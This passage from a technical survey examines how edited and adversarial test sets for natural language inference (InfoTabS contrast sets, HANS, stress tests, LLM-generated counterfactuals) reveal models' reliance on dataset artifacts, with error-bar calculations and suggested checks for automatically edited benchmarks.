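With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 1,800, this is 1.12 points, and a 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, or ±2.2 points. At 75% accuracy, the interval is ±2.0 points. The error on the gap between two separate sets combines the two:

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{SE_{\alpha 1}^2 + SE_{\alpha 2}^2} = \sqrt{1.02^2 + 1.12^2} \approx 1.52$$

So the paragraph model's gap is 9.3 ± 3.0 points.

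That interval is too narrow, because nine hypotheses share each table. If a table is confusing, the model may get several of them wrong together, and 1,800 pairs then carry less information than 1,800 independent ones. For such cases, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group. When all groups have *m* items and *ρ* is the average correlation between the scores of two items in a group, the formula amounts to multiplying the ordinary error by

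$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Nobody seems to have published *ρ* for InfoTabS, but Miller's measurements on other benchmarks give a rough idea of its size. On RACE-H, where several questions share a reading passage, clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 1.10, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.09. On MGSM, where each group is one math problem in ten languages, the factor was 1.88, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.28. Hypotheses about one table are probably more like the RACE-H questions.

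| Assumed *ρ* | Factor for nine items | Interval on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | ±3.0 |
| 0.09 (like RACE-H) | 1.31 | ±3.9 |
| 0.28 (like MGSM) | 1.80 | ±5.4 |

The paragraph model's gap of 9.3 points is well outside all three intervals. The structured model's gap of 6.0 points is outside the middle interval and only just outside the widest. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals of this type, which assume that average scores follow a bell curve, can fail when there are fewer than a few hundred datapoints or when questions are clustered. InfoTabS has only 200 tables per test set, so these intervals are approximate.

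Comparisons between two models on the same test set can be more precise because the same items tend to be hard for both. Miller recommends computing the error from the item-by-item differences, which removes this shared variation. The structured format's lead of 3.5 points on α2 has an interval of about ±3.1 if the two sets of scores are treated as uncorrelated, and about ±2.2 if their correlation is 0.5. Both intervals ignore clustering.

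Pairing originals with their edits can widen the confidence interval on the accuracy gap. A model that gives both versions the same label is right on one exactly when it is wrong on the other, so the correlation between its results on the two can be negative. The wider interval is still the correct one, so benchmark builders can't count on pairing to reduce the number of items they need.

### Did later systems close the gap?

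Two later studies trained RoBERTa-Large in new ways and reported scores on both sets. Neeraja and colleagues made four cumulative changes. They wrote more grammatical sentences for the table rows, trained the model on MultiNLI before InfoTabS, kept only the four rows of each table most similar to the hypothesis, and added dictionary or Wikipedia definitions of the row keys.

*Enhancing Tabular Reasoning with Pattern Exploiting Training* has the model read the table and the hypothesis with a gap between them and fill the gap with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". RoBERTa learned language by filling in missing words, so this format is meant to make better use of what it already knows.

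| System | α1 (%) | α2 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph (2020) | 74.88 | 65.55 | 9.3 |
| Better sentences (2021) | 75.29 | 66.50 | 8.8 |
| … plus MultiNLI first | 78.27 | 71.87 | 6.4 |
| … plus fewer rows | 78.13 | 70.90 | 7.2 |
| … plus definitions | 78.42 | 71.97 | 6.5 |
| Structured, MultiNLI first (2021) | 78.66 | 72.33 | 6.3 |
| Fill-in-the-blank, best on α2 (2022) | 77.33 | 72.40 | 4.9 |
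| Fill-in-the-blank, best on α1 (2022) | 79.05 | 70.61 | 8.4 |

The gap narrowed, and on α1 the best of these systems matched a single human annotator (78.52%), but on α2 they still scored more than 5 points below one (77.74%).

Most of the improvement came from training on MultiNLI first, which added 5.4 points on α2 and 3.0 on α1. Neeraja and colleagues argue that InfoTabS alone has too few examples to teach the difference between words like "before" and "after", and that MultiNLI supplies them. After this training the model got both Janet Leigh sentences right. The explanation is plausible and fits the earlier finding that models trained only on MultiNLI do no worse on α2 than on α1. But with the structured format, the same training raised both scores by about the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed (6.3 points against 6.0).

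The 4.9-point gap probably understates the typical gap. It is the smallest among the 24 combinations of training method and table format in the 2022 study, where the average gap is 8.1 points and the largest is 9.4. The six combinations that began with a mixture of four inference datasets have an average gap of 6.7 points, compared with 8.6 for the other eighteen, so broader training seems to help.

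Overall scores also hide many changes in individual answers. Neeraja and colleagues compared the answers of the 2020 paragraph model and their final model item by item. On α2, 14.33% of the items went from wrong to right and 9.27% from right to wrong. They suspect that the older model had guessed the second group correctly from artifacts that the new input format disrupted. That may be true of some of them, but two training runs of the same model also disagree on some items. Without measuring that disagreement, it is hard to say how many of the losses come from the change of model.

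### What a drop can prove

When a model's score falls by more than the noise and people's scores do not, the model was getting some of the ordinary items right for reasons that no longer work after a small change of wording. Given the evidence that the edits kept the reasoning similar, I think reliance on artifacts best explains most of the fall for the 2020 models on α2. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the fall comes from gaps in the training data rather than a limit of the model.

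A high score on an edited test set doesn't show that a model has the ability being tested. Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, because annotators can't write every variant of an item. A model may handle every "over" and "under" in a test set and still fail on a change that no editor thought of. Gardner and colleagues add that the same is true of ordinary test sets, so this is no reason to prefer them.

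A low hypothesis-only score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by copying every SNLI pair three times, once per label, and replacing the premise with the label's name. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, but a model that reads both parts gets a perfect score without any inference.

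They found a milder version in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.10%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model missed. One of those items has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the added noun is "camera". In the training data, children near a camera are usually smiling, so the noun makes contradiction a good guess. An edit to the hypothesis that keeps "camera" in the premise could leave this cue in place or reverse it, depending on the new label.

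Models that see the full input can use the premise even when hypothesis-only models score high. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the premises of SNLI items to create cases that a hypothesis-only model must fail, and full-input models got most of them right.

A more basic worry is that unfamiliar test data may not reveal shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets commonly used to test generalization, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts. They measured reliance as the relative loss in accuracy on SQuAD items that the shortcut can't solve.

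If the other datasets expose shortcuts, the two rankings should agree. They mostly did for three of the datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.75 or more (1 means the same order). The correlation was 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary SQuAD test items. So two of the five supposedly harder tests were much worse than the ordinary SQuAD items at finding models that rely on shortcuts.

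This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the same shortcuts about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD, and a model that learns a shortcut from one dataset can still benefit from it on another.

This is a problem for α3, whose hypotheses come mostly from the same workers as the training data and were not edited. It matters less for α2, where the labels were flipped, so most inherited cues now point to the wrong label. To account for the cues that still help, one could build on the method of Štefánik and colleagues without collecting new data. One could run a hypothesis-only classifier on α2, set aside the items it gets right, and report each model's accuracy on the rest separately.

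## Edits made by rules and by language models

Experts edited the α2 hypotheses by hand, which limits the set to about 1,200 flipped labels. A program can make thousands of edits and keep each original beside its new version, but the main difficulty is knowing how each edit affects the label.

### Rules that predict the label

Gupta and colleagues (2021) wrote rules of this kind for InfoTabS. Their program parses a hypothesis, finds the names, numbers and dates in it, and works out how they relate to the table's title. It then swaps a name or changes a number.

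Whether a sentence stays true or false when its number is changed depends on the word before the number, a property linguists call monotonicity. Raising the number after "over" keeps a false sentence false, and lowering it keeps a true sentence true. For example, if a film does not run for over 3 hours, it does not run for over 4 either.

| Word before the number | Label that survives a higher number | Label that survives a lower number |
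|---|---|---|
| over, more than, after | contradiction | entailment |
| under, less than, before | entailment | contradiction |

The hypothesis that *Bridesmaids*, a 125-minute film, runs for "over 3 hrs" is false, and a program can raise the 3 to any larger number without checking the table, because the hypothesis will stay false. Lowering the number can change the label, since "over 2½ hrs" is still false but "over 2 hrs" is true, and the program cannot find the boundary from the sentence alone. The rules also assume that the hypothesis contains no negation. Raising the number in "Bridesmaids does not run for over 3 hours" keeps a true hypothesis true, rather than a false one false.

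The program made all the label-preserving edits and some of the flips from entailment to contradiction. An annotator made the flips from contradiction to entailment and corrected the number changes that had failed to flip the label. The set has no neutral examples.

This produced 2,891 edited items from α1, of which 1,203 kept their label and 1,688 changed it, and another 11,550 from the training data. One edit that changed the label turned an album "with a length of 46 minutes" into one of 56 minutes. Another kept the label by changing a false release date from 1979 to 1989. Some hypotheses had several edits and others had none, so Gupta and colleagues scored one edit per original, 967 for α1 and 4,274 for the training data. The full model below is RoBERTa-Large, given both the table and the hypothesis.

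| Model | Source of the items | Originals (%) | Label kept (%) | Label flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | α1 | 68.94 | 69.56 | 51.48 |
| Hypothesis-only | α1 | 63.52 | 60.27 | 31.02 |
| Full model | training data | 99.44 | 92.98 | 53.92 |
| Hypothesis-only | training data | 96.39 | 70.23 | 19.23 |

The label-preserving edits are a useful control that α2 lacks. They put unfamiliar names and numbers into the α1 hypotheses, and the full model's score did not fall, so odd wording is unlikely to explain the model's 17-point loss on the flipped items. The control does not show whether the model uses the edited words, because a model that did not use them would also keep its score.

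Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the structure of the hypothesis and ignores its content. This is too strong for the full model, which got 51.48% of the flips right, 20 percentage points more than the classifier without tables. Its two scores imply that it got both versions right for at least 20% of the pairs, whereas a model that always repeated its first answer would never get both right.

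The hypothesis-only scores also help explain why RoBERTa-Large without tables fell by only 12 points from α1 to α2. If such a classifier gets 63.52% of the entailments and contradictions right, its α1 average implies only about 54% accuracy on the neutrals, which is too low to explain the small drop by itself. If its guesses stayed the same on α2, it would score at most 42.5%, about six points below its actual score. The difference probably comes from words that the experts added or removed, which pointed the classifier to the new label. This estimate assumes that the 967 originals are typical of α1 and that α1 resembles the unedited α2.

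In the training-data rows, harmless edits lowered the hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy from 96% to 70%, so it had memorized much of the exact wording. This is a reason not to build a test from examples that a model has already seen.

### Rules applied to the table

A program can also edit the premise. Gupta and colleagues swapped the "Length" rows in the tables for *Breakfast in America* and *Bridesmaids*, along with the hypotheses about length. Every label stayed correct, although both tables became false. To create examples with flipped labels, three annotators changed the tables by hand.

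On 942 such flips made from α1, the full model scored 44.01%, compared with 71.99% on the originals. The drop could come from artifacts in the hypothesis, which is unchanged and so still points to the old label, or from real facts that RoBERTa may have memorized from Wikipedia. To separate these causes, Gupta and colleagues looked at items that the full model got right on the real table and wrong on the altered one. Items that the hypothesis-only classifier had also gotten right on the original made up 33% of all pairs, and artifacts could have supplied the answer there. Items it had gotten wrong made up another 12%, which suggests memorization. Some of that 12% may be mislabeled, since the annotators' cross-check found only 87% of the flipped labels correct.

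Deleting table rows can change a label to neutral, which is awkward to do by editing the hypothesis. Crowd workers marked the rows that decide each hypothesis, and a program removed them. The full model should then have changed its entailment and contradiction predictions to neutral, but on α1 it failed to do so for about three quarters of each. It may have inferred some answers from the remaining rows or from memory, but a failure rate this high is hard to explain without artifacts.

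### Inoculation

A model may fail on edited items because it can't do the task or because its training data never required it to. Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed inoculation to distinguish these causes. The tester fine-tunes the trained model on a few edited examples, then scores it again on the ordinary and edited test sets. If the gap between the two scores closes, the training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model is probably too weak. If the edited score rises and the ordinary score falls, the two sets may conflict, for example because the model had been using artifacts that the edits reverse.

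Gupta and colleagues (2021) found the last of these patterns.

| Edited examples used | α1 (%) | α2 (%) | α3 (%) | Flipped items from α1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.88 | 65.55 | 64.94 | 51.48 |
| 100 | 67.44 | 62.17 | 58.51 | 57.91 |
| 300 | 67.24 | 61.84 | 58.62 | 57.49 |

They suggest that the model had exploited artifacts in the original data that did not help on the edited data. But the model probably just learned to answer "neutral" less often, because the edited examples contained no neutrals. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, its accuracy on the α1 originals without neutrals hardly changed, going from 68.94% to 68.05%. Since a third of α1 is neutral, the overall scores imply that accuracy on the neutrals fell from about 87% to 66%. Adding some unedited neutrals to the fine-tuning set would test this explanation.

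Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, repeated the experiment on InfoTabS with five kinds of edit: misspellings, negations, numbers, places and paraphrases. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on 500 examples of one kind, or on 500 of each kind together, and tested it on 1,000 held-out examples of each kind.

| Fine-tuned on | α1 (%) | α2 (%) | Negation items (%) | Number items (%) | Place items (%) |
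|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 72.72 | 64.83 | 46.90 | 67.20 | 70.20 |
| negations | 66.94 | 64.56 | 71.90 | 69.60 | 69.70 |
| numbers | 62.06 | 60.83 | 49.60 | 85.40 | 83.00 |
| places | 55.78 | 58.67 | 53.90 | 84.60 | 86.10 |
| all five kinds | 72.62 | 64.34 | 66.06 | 82.02 | 80.52 |

Training on numbers raised the score on the number items by 18 points but lowered it by 4 points on α2 and nearly 11 on α1. Training on places raised the score on the number items almost as much. Practice with place names seems unlikely to teach arithmetic, so the gain probably comes from both sets being mostly contradictions, because replacing a number or a place at random usually makes a true sentence false. A model could improve on both by answering "contradiction" more often, which would also explain its losses on the balanced α1.

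Mixing all five kinds of edit nearly removed the drop on α1. But no training scheme improved the α2 score by more than half a point, so training on automatic edits did not carry over to the experts' edits. Improvement on the kind of edit used in fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped using shortcuts.

Gupta and colleagues (2023) put examples in the prompt for language models that are costly to fine-tune. GPT-3.5 averaged 57.6% on the edited items when the prompt gave only the task, and 64.0% when it also described the relevant kind of edit and included worked examples of it. Worked examples from ordinary InfoTabS raised the average about as much, to 64.2%, so the improvement probably came from the worked reasoning and not from warning the model about the edits.

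### Language models as editors

Language models can make changes that no list of rules covers, including the flips from contradiction to entailment that had required a person. Early attempts had very unreliable labels. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) retrieved passages likely to suggest a different label, extracted their keywords, and had GPT-3 work those words into MultiNLI hypotheses. In a manual check of 100 results, 40% had the wrong label. *CORE* used retrieval because GPT-3 tended to repeat itself. Without keywords, GPT-3 used negation in about 15% of its edits, twice the rate with keywords. For example, it changed "My taxes are $135" to "My taxes are not $135" without keywords and to "My taxes are probably over $135" with them.

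Newer systems check each edit and try again. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe a system called iFlip that has three steps:

1. A language model receives a text, its current label and a target label, and writes an edited version.
2. A separate classifier, such as BERT, labels the edited text. If it gives the target label, the process stops.
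3. Otherwise the language model gets feedback and revises its edit, up to a fixed number of rounds. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced it, or written criticism from the language model itself.

They measure validity by the label flipping rate, the share of texts on which the classifier's answer changes:

$$\text{LFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[M(x_i) \neq M(\tilde{x}_i)]$$

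Here $M$ is the classifier, $x_i$ is an original text and $\tilde{x}_i$ is its edited version. Minimality is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' sentence-encoder vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The table compares the results on SNLI hypotheses for iFlip with written criticism and for a single prompt asking for a minimal edit.

| Editing model | Flipping rate, single prompt (%) | Flipping rate, iFlip (%) | Similarity, single prompt | Similarity, iFlip |
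|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 40.4 | 77.0 | 0.882 | 0.901 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.4 | 75.4 | 0.918 | 0.906 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 53.4 | 68.0 | 0.929 | 0.861 |

Across all experiments, which also covered film reviews and news topics, iFlip raised the flipping rate by 78.8% relative to the competing methods and lowered similarity by 4.95%. It was important to stop as soon as the label flipped, because further rounds sometimes undid a successful edit.

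A similar trade-off appears in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), where language models edited records from an income dataset to change their own predictions. They succeeded 97% of the time on average when they could change anything, and 36% when the prompt asked for the smallest change. More capable models were not clearly better at this.

iFlip counts an edit as valid if BERT changes its answer, but a test set needs edits that change the correct answer. If BERT treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, adding "not" can count as a success even when the true label is still neutral. The opposite case is worse for a benchmark. If an edit changes the true label but BERT relies on a shortcut and gives its old answer, the edit is what a tester wants, yet iFlip would send it back for revision until BERT's answer changed.

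Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on a set of SNLI pairs, and it scored 40.9%. Adding hypotheses revised by people raised the score to 58.4%, while adding hypotheses revised by iFlip gave between 37.5% and 44.1%, depending on the feedback iFlip received. Written criticism, which had done so well at flipping BERT's answer, gave the lowest score. Wang and colleagues don't present these results as evidence of wrong labels, but wrong labels would explain them. People may also have made more instructive edits.

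### Several models as judges

Other systems have language models check the label. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) generates new hypotheses instead of editing old ones. For each SNLI premise, it retrieves similar examples with each label and gives them to Llama 4 Scout, which writes a hypothesis for a chosen label. The system keeps the hypotheses that a RoBERTa classifier gets wrong. Three other language models then label these hypotheses, and the system adds one to the classifier's training data only if all three give it the intended label. It then retrains the classifier and repeats the cycle.

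This raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-Base from 88.48% to 92.60% on SNLI and from 54.67% to 71.99% on MultiNLI. Training on the unchecked hypotheses already gave 91.68% on SNLI, so the judges added less than a point there. Some wrong labels are tolerable in training data, but every wrong label in a test set makes the score less accurate.

Keeping only the items that a classifier gets wrong also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 10% of the generated hypotheses are mislabeled and that the classifier is right 88% of the time. It fails on 12% of the correctly labeled hypotheses, which is 10.8% of the whole batch. It also appears to fail on a mislabeled hypothesis whenever it gives the true answer, which adds at least 8.8%. So about 45% of the hypotheses that reach the judges are mislabeled.

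In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models judged 529 edited restaurant reviews that people had already labeled. The models rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the good ones, partly for awkward wording or other changes of meaning. Of the edits they accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits. At these rates, about a fifth of the accepted hypotheses in the example above would still be mislabeled. Three judges should catch more, unless they also misjudge the items that classifiers get wrong.

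Requiring every judge to accept a hypothesis also changes what the test measures. In VAULT's comparison, one judge accepted 16,147 hypotheses and all three accepted only 6,438. Three language models agree on those 6,438, so a test made of them would tend to be easy for similar models.

Román Jaimes edited premises and left the hypotheses unchanged. The study found the word pairs in SNLI that best predict each label, such as "nobody is", and had GPT-5 mini rewrite the premises of examples whose hypotheses contain them. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had to approve each result, and the test portion was then checked by hand. Every hypothesis appears twice with different labels, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't get both right, and its contrast consistency was 0%.

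ELECTRA-Small, given both sentences, had 81.6% accuracy on the 468 pairs of items but only 63.5% consistency. Fine-tuning on 14,631 similar edits and their originals raised consistency to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn afresh for each pass through the data, kept consistency at 81.0% and gave 88.4% accuracy on ordinary SNLI. Much of the accuracy lost through inoculation can therefore come from leaving out the ordinary examples.

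The gain in consistency is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning data and the test came from the same process, so the model may have learned how GPT-5 mini edits. In one example, the hypothesis is "A tall human standing", and the edit adds "tall" to the premise to make the pair an entailment. If the editor often copies words from the hypothesis, shared words become a cue for entailment. Another weakness is that GPT-5 mini judged its own edits.

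### Artifacts in text written by models

Language models also leave artifacts in the hypotheses they write. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had language models write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises, using the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. They then trained BERT on those hypotheses alone.

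| Writer of the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with (%) | Classifier trained on the same writer (%) | Classifier trained on SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI crowd workers | 92.7 | 72 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 96 | 88 |
| Llama-2 70B | 89.7 | 91 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7 | 86 | 65 |

GPT-4's labels were as good as the crowd workers', but the label could be predicted from its hypotheses alone 96% of the time. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. Other words that signaled the label, such as "There" and "couch", came from the examples in the instructions. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, reports that a simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's hypotheses. On SNLI, a classifier using the ten best words barely beat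 always guessing the most common label.

The last column of the table matters most for a test set. A classifier that had learned its cues from human-written SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new ones written by people. Models that rely on those cues would therefore score well on a test that GPT-4 wrote in this way, even though the test was meant to expose them.

These models date from 2023 and wrote whole hypotheses. An editor that changes only two words has less room to leave patterns, but those two words may still carry a strong one, as GPT-3's negations did. Newer models show little sign of writing like crowd workers either. The hypotheses in VAULT, from 2025, average 98 to 100 characters, compared with 37 or 38 in SNLI, and often contain "could" and "would". In Mistral's hypotheses, 98% of the uses of "could" were in neutral ones.

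### What to check in an automatically edited test set

Most of the checks for expert edits apply here too, but automatic editing needs some further ones.

1. Have people label a random sample, with enough items for each direction of change. When a reviewer checked 50 label-preserving edits for Ravuru and Srivastava that a language model had already approved, 45 had the right label, and the errors were mostly subtle drifts to neutral. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. If 10% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and that loss could easily pass for a shortcut.
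2. Keep the models under test, and their close relatives, out of the writing and judging. Publish the number of edits that the judges rejected, and have people look at a sample of those as well.
3. Train one hypothesis-only classifier on the original training data and another on part of the edited set, then test both on the rest. The first finds old cues that still work and the second finds new ones. Asking a language model to guess without the premise is a weaker check. That seems to be how *SEA-NLI* got its below-chance scores, and a model that has not trained on a dataset has had no opportunity to learn its artifacts. Such a score may only mean that the model kept answering "neutral", which would give an F1 of about 17% averaged over three balanced labels.
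4. If the edits change premises, train a premise-only classifier too, and compare the number of shared words across labels.
5. Train a classifier to tell edited texts from originals. If it succeeds easily, look at what gives the edits away, starting with length.
6. Check that the edits fall on the words that decide the label. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures the share of a model's changes that fall on evidence marked by people. This catches an edit that rewrites half the sentence to change one fact, which a similarity score may miss.
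7. Make label-preserving edits with the same program or language model, and score them separately. If accuracy falls on these too, the new wording is causing at least part of the trouble.

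## Other ways of building adversarial test sets

Editing hypotheses is one of several ways to build a test on which shortcuts fail. Other researchers have written rules that generate new sentences, altered the premise instead of the hypothesis, or chosen test items based on a model's errors. Sets built this last way tend to be the hardest, but critics doubt that they allow a fair comparison between models.

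### Tests built by rule

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made each hypothesis by copying a premise from the SNLI training data and replacing one word. For example, they changed "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar". The second sentence contradicts the first because SNLI assumes that both describe the same event. Replacing a word with a synonym or a more general word gives an entailment.

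Every replacement word already occurs in SNLI's training data, so unseen words can't explain a model's errors. A filter removed sentences in which the new word formed a two-word phrase that is rare on Wikipedia, such as "Michael Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Three crowd workers then checked each premise-hypothesis pair.

Glockner and colleagues estimate that people get 94.1% of the 8,193 pairs right, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's test set, so the new pairs are easier for people. Models of the time did much worse on them than on SNLI. When trained on SNLI, Decomposable Attention, which matches up the words of the two sentences and ignores their order, fell from 84.7% on SNLI's test set to 51.9% on the new pairs. ESIM, a recurrent network, fell from 87.9% to 65.6%.

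The errors come partly from the two sentences sharing nearly all their words, which misleads a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment, and partly from missing knowledge. ESIM got 40.2% of the items right when their word pair had never appeared in a training contradiction, and 98.5% when it had appeared at least 100 times. It was right on 96% of the color swaps and 3% of the planet swaps. By the fairness standard of Geiger and colleagues, the planet errors reflect gaps in SNLI more than a weakness in ESIM.

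The set has a large artifact of its own. It contains 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and only 47 neutrals, so always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system in the study. Glockner and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to the ordinary test set. It also soon stopped being difficult. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019), BERT-Base scored 92.2% and BERT-Large 94.2%, about the estimated human level. Chien and Kalita credit this mainly to BERT's pretraining on a large body of text.

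*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set built to contradict three versions of the shared-words shortcut. HANS uses templates to generate whole sentences.

| A model assumes entailment when | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." | "The doctor paid the actor." |
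| the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." | "The actor danced." |
| the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." | "The artist slept." |

Each version has five templates on which the shortcut gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template has 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for describing something implausible, such as a book reading a student. Some templates depend on a verb that can take either a noun or a clause, such as "believed". For these, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each construction in the MultiNLI training data.

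MultiNLI has few training examples that would teach a model not to use the shortcut. 2,158 examples fit its broadest version, and only 261 go against it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could handle them with another shortcut. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT-Base, got nearly every HANS item right where the shortcut works. Where it fails, they mostly scored below 10%. Guessing would give 50%, because HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both labels, so their mistakes probably didn't come from using the shortcut.

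Larger models did better, but unevenly. On the items where the shortcut fails, Chien and Kalita's BERT-Large scored 83.4% on the first version in the table, 31.4% on the second and 44.7% on the third. Their BERT-Base results also suggest caution about any single score. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", their model got 72.9% and McCoy and colleagues' BERT-Base got 0%, although both scored about 84% on MultiNLI. Differences in fine-tuning, perhaps as small as the random seed, seem to determine whether the model uses word order here.

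McCoy and colleagues also added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, equal to about 8% of its size, and most models then did very well on HANS. Some of this improvement came from memorizing. When they left passive sentences that entail their hypotheses out of the added examples, BERT scored 0% on sentences of that type, probably because it had learned from the remaining examples that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

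In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted 100 MultiNLI errors made by one of the best models of the time according to their cause, then wrote rules to generate test items for six of the causes. The table compares that model's scores with those that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) report for RoBERTa in *Adversarial NLI*. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. On ordinary MultiNLI items, the earlier model scores about 74% and RoBERTa about 91%.

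| Test | Rule | Label | 2018 model (%) | RoBERTa, 2019 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | pair a sentence with a copy that has one word replaced by its opposite | always contradiction | 15.1 | 81.6 |
| Numbers | change a number, or put "more than" or "less than" before it | all three | 21.2 | 62.1 |
| Word overlap | add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | unchanged | 47.2 | 67.9 |
| Negation | add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | unchanged | 39.5 | 61.9 |
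| Length | add "and true is true" five times to the premise | unchanged | 48.2 | 88.0 |
| Spelling | misspell a word in the hypothesis | unchanged | 51.1 | 86.2 |

Four of the six tests keep the label, so the old cues predict it as before, and the tests check whether irrelevant material changes the model's answer. RoBERTa still lost nearly 30 points when an empty clause containing "not" followed the hypothesis. This is good evidence that it used negation as a cue, although people don't write sentences like these, and some of the loss may come from their strangeness. Human annotators agreed with the intended label on 91% of the sampled word-overlap items and 85% of the sampled length items.

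The other two tests are weaker. Every antonym item is a contradiction, so a model that always predicts contradiction scores 100%. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules label most of the number items. Adding the Adversarial NLI training data raised RoBERTa's score on the number test from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its negation score barely changed, at 62.2%.

### Tests edited by people who know the data

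It is harder to write rules that change a natural sentence's label than rules that add a clause. Gardner and colleagues point out that a program that could change labels this way would usually have to be able to perform the task already. They therefore had researchers edit the items by hand to make contrast sets. These cover ten datasets, including film reviews, pairs of photos, grammatical parsing and several kinds of reading comprehension. None is a natural language inference benchmark. The closest is Perspectrum, where the task is to decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim.

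About a person-week of work produced up to 1,000 items for many of the datasets. Parsing items took longer, at 15 minutes per sentence. The models tested were at or near the state of the art in 2020, and all of them scored lower on the edited items. The drop ranged from 4.6 points on Perspectrum to 25.7 on DROP, where the score fell from 79.9% to 54.2%. DROP's questions require counting and arithmetic over a paragraph.

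The DROP edits give some evidence on whether such declines come from shortcuts or from harder reasoning. Some edits added a reasoning step to the question, which would break the rule behind α2. The model had an F1 score of 67.5 on those edits but only 47.3 on edits that rearranged the order of events. In the original data, questions about order usually mention events in the same order as the paragraph, so a model could answer from position alone. The model therefore lost more on edits that removed this cue than on edits that added a reasoning step.

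Gardner and colleagues want dataset authors to do the editing themselves and publish the contrast sets with the dataset. Editors who start years later already know which models exist and where they fail, and may unintentionally target those failures. Gardner and colleagues argue that late contrast sets are still better than none, and all ten of their own were late.

When the premise is a table, an editor can change the facts in it. Jain and colleagues used TabPert to do this with 47 of the α1 tables and their 423 hypotheses. A program first shuffled values between tables. Annotators then repaired impossible results, such as a person who dies before being born, and made up to three new versions of each table. In one, they changed the table to flip the label of the original hypothesis. In another, they rewrote the hypothesis to flip the label, changing the table where necessary. For the third,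 they wrote new hypotheses that needed similar reasoning. This gave 982 pairs.

| | Original pairs (%) | Altered pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, whole table | 78.91 | 61.26 |
| RoBERTa-Large, relevant rows only | 74.11 | 65.85 |
| RoBERTa-Large, hypothesis only | 64.32 | 44.85 |
| People | 84.8 | 85.8 |

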